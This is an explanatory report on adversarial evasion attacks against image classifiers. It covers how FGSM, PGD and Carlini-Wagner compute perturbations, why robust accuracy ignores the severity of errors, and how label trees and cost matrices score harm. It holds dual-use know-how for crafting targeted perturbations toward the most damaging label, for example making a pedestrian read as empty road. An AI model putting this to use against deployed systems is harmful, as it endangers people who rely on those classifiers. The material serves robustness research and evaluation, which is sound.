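# Evaluating adversarial evasion attacks beyond accuracy: error costs and label structure

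## What an evasion attack is and what robust accuracy leaves out

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model misclassify it. The attacker changes only the input, not the model, for example by altering pixel values in a photograph, changing words in an email or putting stickers on a road sign. A person can usually still recognize what the altered photograph shows. Researchers described such attacks on spam filters as early as 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find small changes that fool a model.

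Most studies measure a model's robustness to evasion attacks by the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. This score counts every wrong label equally, although mistaking one dog breed for another does little harm and calling a malignant tumour benign can be fatal. Fewer studies examine which wrong label the attack produced and how much harm it does. They rely on two additional concepts, a tree of labels and a table of error costs.

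### The classifier and the attacker

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) denotes the list of logits by Z(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, if a photograph of a pedestrian yields logits of 4.0 for "pedestrian", 3.5 for "cyclist" and −1.0 for "empty road", the probabilities are about 62%, 38% and 0.4%. An attacker has to close a gap of 0.5 between logits to get the label "cyclist" and a gap of 5 to get "empty road".

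The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning first by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data, labels or model parameters during training, so the model is already damaged when it goes into use. In an evasion attack, the attacker targets a finished model, one input at a time.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, they know everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute exactly how each logit responds to each pixel. In the black-box setting, they may be able to send inputs and read the answers, but they know little or nothing else about the model. Grey-box settings lie between these two. NIST studies the white-box setting because it tests a system against the worst case. White-box attacks also matter in practice because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker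 with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the altered inputs against the real one. This works because adversarial examples (inputs altered in this way) can transfer, meaning that they succeed against a model other than the one they were made on.

Finally, attacks differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a chosen one, so its results depend on which label is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report an average case, where the target is drawn at random from the wrong labels; a best case, where it is the easiest wrong label to reach; and a worst case, where it is the hardest. "Worst" here means worst for the attacker, so the label that would do the most damage to whoever relies on the model could be any of the wrong labels.

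### Norms and the budget

If attackers could change an image without limit, they could replace it with a picture of something else, and the new label would be correct. So each evaluation sets a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change is measured with a norm, a rule that combines thousands of small differences into a single number.

The two most common norms are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can spread thinly over the whole image or concentrate in one place.

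*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed budgets, which have become the usual ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the L-infinity budget is 8/255 and the L2 budget is 0.5. Computers store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction in each colour channel. For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) gives 3.0 as the reference value for L2.

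The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). An attacker who changes every number by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times what the L2 budget permits. But the L2 budget lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget rules out. Scores under the two norms are therefore not comparable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 defended models from the leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 models among them had an average robust accuracy of 76.36% under the L2 budget and 53.44% under the L-infinity budget, though the two averages cover different sets of models.

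Croce and colleagues rely on budgets that researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same for every altered image within them. The rest of this report depends on that assumption, because the severity of an error can be judged only if the prediction is clearly wrong. The assumption holds only approximately. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, call such distances inadequate measures of similarity, but use one themselves because they lack a better alternative.

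### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is strictly defined as the fraction of inputs that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for this kind of budget, even for a single-layer network, so papers instead report the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. This figure is an upper bound on the strict one because the attack may have missed perturbations that work. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, often a very low one, because they cover only the inputs for which a proof rules out every error.

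The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 shows how a different attack can lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. One model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. An evaluation adapted to that model's defence then lowered its score to 73.10%, which put it in second place. As of April 2026, the first-placed model correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones. A model trained normally, with no defence, correctly classified 94.78% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones.

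Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. This is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. For an untargeted attack on images that the model first got right, the two measures give the same information. The leader's accuracy fell from 93.68% to 73.71%, so the attack succeeded on about 21% of those images. For a targeted attack, the two measures can differ. If the attacker wanted "empty road" and the model wrongly outputs "cyclist", the attack has failed, but robust accuracy still drops.

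Neither number records which wrong label the model gave, except that a targeted success means it gave the one the attacker had picked. Bunzel observes that papers on new defences still almost always report two figures, accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. (Bunzel criticises them for a different omission, how accurate an undefended model would have been.) On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 38 models in Bunzel's survey averaged 32.12% accuracy under attack, so about two labels in three were wrong, and the score gives no further information about those errors. NIST treats risk as a matter of how far a threat reaches and how severe the outcome would be, and robust accuracy covers at most the first.

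### A tree for likeness, a matrix for harm

One way to tell errors apart is to arrange the labels in a tree. The leaves are the fine labels, the classes the model predicts, such as "Siamese cat". Coarse labels, such as "cat", are one level up, and broader groups are above those. The hierarchical distance between two labels is the height of the lowest node that contains both. For Siamese and Persian cats, that node is "cat", one level up, so their distance is 1. For a Siamese cat and a beagle, it might be "pet", at distance 2. A misclassification is a coarse error if the predicted label is outside the true label's coarse group.

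Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, used this distance to examine well-known image classifiers that were not under attack. Newer classifiers made far fewer mistakes on ImageNet than older ones, but their mistakes were about as severe. The paper also notes that the organisers of the ImageNet competition once computed a hierarchical error alongside the ordinary ones, but dropped it after finding that all of them ranked the entries in the same order. That was reasonable for a contest about ranking, but the argument is weaker when an adversary is choosing among the wrong labels. Even without an adversary, two classifiers with the same accuracy can err differently. In *H²EDL* (2026), a classifier built around a tree of aircraft types named the right manufacturer in 46.2% of its errors, against 38.9% for a conventional one, with practically no difference in accuracy.

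Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, applied the measure to evasion attacks. They give the example of video surveillance, where mistaking "playing" for "running" is a minor error but mistaking "robbing" for "running" may be serious. Alongside robust accuracy, they report the Average Mistake, which is the mean hierarchical distance over misclassified inputs only. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) points out that a model can improve its Average Mistake just by making additional mild errors.

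The surveillance example doesn't fit the tree well, though. Robbing and running are presumably not much further apart as movements than playing and running are. Labeling a robbery as running is serious because the robbery goes unnoticed. A cost matrix records this kind of consequence directly. Its entry in row j and column k is the harm done when an input of class j receives the label k. Zhang and Evans call the true class of the attacked input the seed class and the class the attack makes the model assign the target class, and they count harm from the point of view of whoever deploys the model. They argue that only some label changes are useful to an attacker. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it harmless and has no use for the reverse error. In the simplest version of the matrix, each entry is 1 if the deployer cares about that change and 0 if not. In the general version,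 it can be any non-negative number.

Distance in a label tree often tracks the harm of an error, but distance is the same in both directions and harm frequently is not. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) make this point about medical images in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*. Calling a benign image malignant and calling a malignant image benign are errors of equal distance in the tree, but the first leads to further tests, with real distress and expense, and the second leaves a cancer untreated. In their preferred setting, a benign image that the model calls malignant has a weight of 5, the reverse error has 20, and confusion within either group has 1. (These weights multiply a training loss, so correct answers also have weight 1; in a cost matrix for scoring, their entries would be zero.) They also report the share of malignant cases that a model calls benign, which is hard to guess from an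 accuracy figure. On a standard set of skin-lesion images, with no attacker involved, it was 39.09% after ordinary training.

The quality of a matrix depends on the judgment of the person who fills it in. The same scheme, applied to prostate tissue, puts all three grades of cancer into one malignant group, so it treats mistaking the most severe grade for the least severe as harmless, and a pathologist might well object to that. A tree also depends on its designer's choices. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) notes that a different hierarchy implies a different impact for the same error, and that one can build a hierarchy to represent impact. Such a tree reflects harm more closely, but the plain distance between two classes is still the same whichever one is mistaken for the other.

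### Two models with the same robust accuracy

An example with invented figures shows how the measures can differ. Two models each classify 100 attacked images of pedestrians and get 40 wrong. Model A mislabels 36 as "cyclist" and 4 as "empty road". Model B mislabels 10 as "cyclist" and 30 as "empty road". In the tree, pedestrian and cyclist share a parent, "road user", so their distance is 1, while "empty road" is at distance 2 from pedestrian. The cost matrix assigns 1 to calling a pedestrian a cyclist, since the car still detects a person there, and 20 to calling a pedestrian an empty road.

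| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Coarse accuracy (any road user) | 96% | 70% |
| Average Mistake | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Mean cost per image | 1.16 | 6.10 |

Coarse accuracy counts "cyclist" as correct because it stays within the group. Model A's Average Mistake is (36 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 40 = 1.10. Its mean cost, which covers all the images and assigns zero to the 60 correct ones, is (36 × 1 + 4 × 20) / 100 = 1.16. The two models have the same standard score, but model B's Average Mistake is about 1.6 times model A's, and its mean cost is more than five times as high. The tree places the empty road one step beyond the cyclist, and no rearrangement of these three labels would show that predicting an empty road may be fatal.

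Robust accuracy and mean cost can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a third model misclassifies only 20 of the 100 images, all as "empty road". Its robust accuracy is 80%, well above model A's, but its mean cost is 4.00, more than three times model A's. The cost of 20 for overlooking a pedestrian is arbitrary, but model A has the lower mean cost whenever overlooking a pedestrian is more than 2.25 times as bad as mistaking one for a cyclist.

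## How FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner compute a perturbation

How an attacker computes the change to a photograph partly determines whether a model mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist or for an empty road. The most familiar methods are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Each combines a loss, a number that measures the attacker's progress, with a search procedure that changes the input to improve that number. The methods differ mainly in the search procedure. The loss determines which wrong label the search moves towards, and an attacker can replace it without changing the rest of the method.

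### Losses and gradients

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a label. In the earlier example, the model gave "pedestrian" a probability of 62%, so the loss for that label is 0.48. "Empty road" had a probability of 0.4%, so its loss is 5.48. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss for the true labels. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, either to raise the loss for the true label or to lower the loss for another label.

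The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to choose the perturbation. The gradient has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. A single backward pass through the network computes every entry. But the gradient describes the loss only very close to the current input, and a perturbation has to move the image some distance away.

### The best step against a linear classifier

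A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the best perturbation has an exact formula. For example, a classifier might multiply three input numbers by the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and add the results to get a score. It outputs label A if the score is positive and label B if negative. For the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), the score is 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.34, so the label is A.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker may change each of the three numbers by up to ε, independently of the others. The attacker therefore lowers the score most by changing every number by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.34. With ε = 0.35, the input becomes (0.25, 0.55, 0.15) and the score is −0.01.

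Under an L2 budget, however, a larger change to one number leaves less room to change the others, so the attacker does best to change each number in proportion to its weight. The shortest change that reaches a score of zero has a length equal to the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, 0.34 / 0.616, or about 0.55. It changes the input by (−0.447, 0.268, −0.179). This is shorter in L2 than the sign step that reaches the same boundary, which has a length of 0.59, but its largest single change is 0.447, compared with 0.34 for the sign step.

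Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the L-infinity case to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the sign step changes the score by ε × m × n. With a fixed budget per pixel, the effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with an average weight of only 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can move the score by 0.96, nearly twice the gap of 0.5 between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" in the earlier example. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions cancel out on average.

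Goodfellow and colleagues found that a linear model for distinguishing handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after a sign step with ε = 0.25. For that model, no other perturbation within the same budget can do more harm to the score.

### FGSM: one step on a linearised loss

Neural networks are not linear, but close to a given input x one can approximate the loss by a linear function:

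L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇L(x, y)

Here y is the true label, δ is the perturbation and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient now plays the part that the weights played in the linear classifier. To raise the approximate loss as far as possible under an L-infinity budget, the attacker again moves every number by the full ε, this time in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry:

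x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

FGSM needs one gradient and no search. It discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it strongly. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a similar method for the L2 norm, Fast Gradient L2, which scales the gradient to the permitted length and so preserves the relative sizes of the changes to different pixels.

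Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels. This is a large change per pixel, but it suits MNIST because nearly every pixel is either black or white and people can still read the altered digits. In one ImageNet example from the paper, changing each pixel by about one brightness step was enough to change the predicted label.

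Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation and rejected it. An image and its FGSM counterpart did not lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, and the function had significantly more pieces along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner, however, measured the target class's logit along straight lines from original images to adversarial ones and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, since a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. Carlini and Wagner also measured over shorter distances, because their attack finds closer adversarial examples than FGSM does. The claim that the network is linear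 over the whole FGSM step looks wrong, but FGSM only needs the gradient's signs to stay roughly right up to ε.

### PGD: many small steps

A small invented example shows what can go wrong when they don't. Suppose an attacker can change two input values by amounts a and b, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and the score is

1 − 2a + b − 4ab

As before, the label flips when the score drops below zero. At the starting point, where a and b are both zero, increasing a lowers the score and increasing b raises it. FGSM therefore moves to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, where the score is 0.5, so the label does not change. A shorter step in the same direction also fails, because the score along that line never falls below 0.44.

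The trouble lies in the last term, which makes the effect of b depend on a. Once a exceeds 0.25, raising b lowers the score. An attacker who takes steps of 0.2 and recomputes the gradient after each one notices the reversal:

| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.20 |

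Step 3 would raise *a* to 0.6, which is beyond the budget, so the attacker sets it back to 0.5. The label flips at step 5, and two more steps lower the score to −0.5, the lowest value within the budget.

This is PGD in miniature. Written out for an image, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

where xₖ is the image after k steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, the operation that returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, projection just means resetting every value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit it crossed. In practice the attacker also keeps every pixel within the valid range from 0 to 1.

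Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, use this random start to distinguish PGD from the older Basic Iterative Method, which takes the same steps but typically begins at the original image. The starting point affects which peak of the loss the search reaches, so the attacker can run the search from several starting points and needs only one run to succeed.

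For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with 7 steps in training and up to 20 in testing. Adding steps or starting points lowers the measured accuracy, with diminishing returns. Their defended MNIST network classified 93.2% of images correctly against 40 steps from one starting point, 90.4% against 40 steps from each of 20 starting points, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

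Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at many different peaks in the loss, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget but all had nearly the same value. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient steps miss.

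Errors with the same loss can still differ in how much harm they cause. Cross-entropy for the true label depends only on the probability the model gives that label. Two peaks where the model gives the true label, "pedestrian", a probability of 1% have the same loss, even if the remaining 99% goes to "cyclist" at one and "empty road" at the other. The evidence that PGD is close to the strongest attack of its kind therefore concerns only how little probability it leaves for the right answer, and the labels at those 100,000 end points could vary widely in severity.

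PGD is still used against much newer systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applied untargeted PGD to the image input of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about pictures, and scored the attack by the drop in answer accuracy.

### Training against the attack

The same paper by Mądry and colleagues turned PGD into a defence. It describes attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

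minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, which the earlier formulas omit because the attacker doesn't change them. The attacker's inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, and the developer's outer problem is to choose parameters that keep that loss low. In adversarial training, the developer alternates between the two, running the attack on each batch of training images and then updating the parameters on the altered images with their true labels.

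Danskin's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the update can hold the perturbation fixed at the attacker's best choice and follow the gradient from there, without accounting for how the best perturbation shifts when the parameters change. These conditions don't fully hold for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD only approximates the best perturbation. In the experiments, the worst-case loss nevertheless fell steadily during training.

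How well the defence works depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured its accuracy under different attacks with a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Altered with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
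| Altered with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images did better on FGSM images than on clean ones but failed completely against PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, to which the network can overfit. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reduced an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images. They tested it only with single-step perturbations, so it may also have been vulnerable to a multi-step attack.

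The objective has the same blind spot as the attack inside it, because it too depends only on the probability of the true label.

### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as far as the budget allows. Carlini and Wagner instead fix a target label t and look for the smallest change that produces it. Their main version measures the change by its L2 norm.

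A computer cannot search for this directly with gradients, because the predicted label stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the requirement "the label is t" with a function f that is zero or negative only when the requirement holds, and minimise a sum:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 length of the perturbation. The constant c sets how much weight the second term gets. They compared seven candidates for f and settled on one that works with logits:

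f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other labels − logit of t, −κ )

This is the logit-margin loss. For the pedestrian image and the target "empty road", the largest other logit is 4.0 and the target's is −1.0, so f starts at 5. It falls as the gap between the two logits narrows. With the constant κ (kappa) set to zero, f reaches zero when the logits are equal, and the max in the formula keeps it from going lower. After that, only the length of the perturbation is left to reduce, so the search moves the image back towards the original until it sits at the boundary.

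Computing the loss from logits rather than probabilities makes the attack more effective. When a model is confident in the true label, the softmax flattens out, and the target's probability hardly responds to small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a loss computed from probabilities was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the search moves towards the target without regard to distance. In their comparison on MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the margin of logits always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 3.47. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but needed an average change of 4.35.

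This difference let Carlini and Wagner's attack defeat defensive distillation, the defence that their paper set out to test. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its logits become about 100 times larger, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients used by older attacks round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The network still had as many adversarial examples as before, and Carlini and Wagner used the logit-margin loss to find one for every image they tried.

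Valid pixels present another difficulty. The altered image must stay between 0 and 1, but resetting pixels after every step can interfere with search methods that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem with a change of variables. They write each pixel as

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel and the search needs no limits at all. They use Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. At the end they round each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store, and repair the attack with a further small search if the rounding has spoilt it.

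If c is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and never reaches the target. If c is too large, the search reaches the target but with a larger perturbation than necessary. For the linear classifier from above, let B be the target and let f equal the score as long as the score is positive. For a given c, the sum is smallest when the attacker changes the input by −c/2 times the weights, which lowers the score by 0.19 × c. With c = 1, the score stops at 0.15 and the attack fails. From c = 1.79 upwards, the score reaches zero, at the same distance of 0.55 that the exact formula gave.

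The threshold for a neural network is not known in advance, so Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. To compare the losses, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 Adam steps in each, which takes up to 200,000 gradients per image and target. FGSM needs one gradient, and PGD needs between 7 and 2,000 in the settings above. Carlini and Wagner note that 1,000 steps were usually almost as good, and that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

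The constant κ sets how far beyond the boundary the attack must go. With κ = 0.1 in the linear example, the attack continues until the score is −0.1, and the distance grows from 0.55 to 0.71. In a neural network, κ = 20 means that the target logit must be at least 20 above every other, which makes the target at least 485 million times as probable as any other class. A larger κ requires a larger perturbation, but the resulting adversarial examples transfer better to other models. Between two MNIST networks that Carlini and Wagner trained on separate halves of the data, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about 20. Transfer to a network with defensive distillation required κ = 40. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) used κ = 20 to study transfer. κ controls how confident the model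 is in the wrong label, but how serious that label is depends entirely on t.

Carlini and Wagner also built versions for the L-infinity and L0 norms. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest single change, so a search that reduces that change lets the second largest grow, then reduces the second while the first grows back. They instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the search succeeds with all changes below it. For the L0 norm, which counts altered pixels, they run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing pixels that contribute little, until the attack no longer works with the pixels that remain.

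### How the loss selects the wrong label

All three methods have an untargeted and a targeted form, which differ only in the loss and in whether the attacker raises or lowers it. In the table, y is the true label, t is the target label and Z is the logit of a label.

| Method | Untargeted | Targeted at t |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)) | x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)) |
| PGD, one step | Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ) | Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ, t)) ) |
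| Carlini-Wagner, f | max( Z(y) − largest other Z, −κ ) | max( largest other Z − Z(t), −κ ) |

The targeted column has a minus sign because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target label. Carlini and Wagner leave out the untargeted form, which they regard as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for running the targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the closest result. Other researchers use the reversed margin in the table. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define the "most adversarial example" as the permitted input for which the true label scores furthest below the highest-scoring wrong label.

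For the pedestrian image, a small change raises the cross-entropy loss of the true label by 0.376 for each unit it adds to the "cyclist" logit and by 0.004 for each unit it adds to the "empty road" logit. These factors are the model's current probabilities for the two labels. An untargeted attack on this loss therefore gives "cyclist" about 90 times the weight of "empty road", only because the model already assigned it a higher probability. The reversed margin gives "empty road" no weight at all unless it becomes the highest-scoring wrong label.

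Now suppose that the attacker can change two numbers by a and b, each by up to 0.5 in either direction. The "pedestrian" logit stays at 4, the "cyclist" logit is 3.5 + 4a − 2b, and the "empty road" logit is −1 + 6a + 6b. An untargeted FGSM step raises a and lowers b, because both changes increase the "cyclist" logit. That logit rises to 6.5, "empty road" stays at −1, and the model outputs "cyclist". A targeted step towards "empty road" raises both a and b. "Empty road" then reaches 5 and "cyclist" 4.5, so the model outputs "empty road". Both attacks use the same model, image, budget and search procedure, and each counts as one error in robust accuracy. The cost matrix used earlier assigns 1 to the untargeted attack's error and 20 to the targeted attack's error.

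An evaluation that runs only untargeted attacks can therefore miss a far more harmful error that the attacker could easily cause. The wrong labels that untargeted attacks produce are far from random. When Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM images on one MNIST network and ran them through a simpler classifier, the two models predicted the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong.

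Whether an attack reaches its chosen target label also depends on the search procedure. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner let the perturbation grow as large as necessary. FGSM's single sign step always found some wrong label, but it hit a randomly chosen one in only 2% of cases and never hit the label that the model considered least likely. When they repeated the sign step in small increments, the rates rose to 99% for random targets and 98% for the least likely label. FGSM is therefore a poor way to judge how severe an attacker could make the errors. If it fails to make a model classify a pedestrian as empty road, the most likely reason is that one step was too crude.

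The loss from one method can also be combined with the search procedure from another. Mądry and colleagues put the Carlini-Wagner loss into PGD and ran it for 30 steps against their defended CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 46.8%, against 45.8% under 20 steps with cross-entropy, so on that network the choice of loss made little difference to the number of errors. (Some papers call this hybrid "CW", although it fixes a budget and does not look for the smallest change.) Gao and colleagues change the image to lower the loss of the true label, which makes the model more confident in the correct answer. They do this to fool audits that treat unusually high confidence as a sign that an image was in the training data. They still use projected sign steps, but add momentum and a shrinking step size because plain PGD proved unstable near very high confidence.

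An attacker who cares about the kind of error can likewise substitute a loss that rewards labels far from the true label in the label tree, or labels with a high error cost.

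## How attacks are compared, and how comparisons go wrong

FGSM and PGD limit the perturbation to a fixed budget, so researchers score them by the share of images that the model still labels correctly at that budget. Carlini-Wagner lets the perturbation grow as large as needed to fool the model. It succeeds on nearly every image against most models, so researchers usually report the mean or median perturbation size instead. A robust accuracy of 45% and a mean distance of 1.5 measure different things, and neither alone shows which attack is stronger or which model is more robust.

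### Two readings of one curve

Both scores depend on the distance from each test image to the nearest input the model gets wrong. If researchers knew these distances, they could plot, for every budget, the share of images whose distance exceeds it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call this a security evaluation curve. It starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered images and falls as the budget grows. Robust accuracy is the height of the curve at one budget, and the median distance is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%. The mean distance is the area under the curve, if images the model already gets wrong count as distance zero.

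The height of the robust accuracy curve at a given budget and the area under the curve can rank two models differently. Suppose one model has a distance of 0.6 for each of four images, while another has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5. At a budget of 0.5, the first model gets all four images right and the second gets only two. But the area under the curve equals the mean distance, which is 0.8 for the second model and 0.6 for the first. The second model also has higher robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0, where it gets two images right and the first gets none.

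Curves measured on real models can also cross. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied image classifiers that subtract one attention map from another to suppress noise. Stacking several such layers reduced the effect of small perturbations, but the protection faded at larger budgets. An evaluation at a single small ε would have shown only the benefit.

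Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, used both kinds of score on the same models. For FGSM and PGD, they plotted accuracy at 41 budgets on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10. For Carlini-Wagner, they reported the mean L2 distance. Some of their classifiers compare an image with one stored example per class. They trained some networks with a Lipschitz penalty, which discourages small changes in the image from causing large changes in the network's internal representation.

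On MNIST, accuracy under PGD and mean Carlini-Wagner distance both indicate that the penalty improves robustness. The prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, where every model without the penalty had dropped to almost zero. The penalty also raised the classifier's mean distance from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the penalized prototype classifier was the most robust of the six models under FGSM and PGD, but its mean distance was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

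These results don't contradict each other. The FGSM and PGD curves use the L-infinity norm and the Carlini-Wagner distances use L2, so the mean distance is not the area under the plotted curves. The distances are also noisy. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the mean distance for two models without the penalty rose between two runs, from 0.36 to 0.46 for one and from 0.32 to 0.40 for the other. The penalty appeared to raise the prototype classifier's mean distance on that dataset from 0.387 to 0.414, a much smaller change than either of those. Khan and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the attack's internal routines.

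### How a weak attack flatters a defence

No attack is certain to find the nearest adversarial example, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one. A weaker attack produces a higher curve and makes the defence look better. On MNIST at ε = 0.20, Khan and colleagues' best classifier scored about 81% under FGSM, 28 percentage points more than under PGD.

PGD can fail too. Mądry and colleagues got lower accuracies by adding steps and starting points, but more steps don't help if the step size is wrong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. Very small steps delay this plateau but don't improve the final result. The number of steps a paper reports is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its attack.

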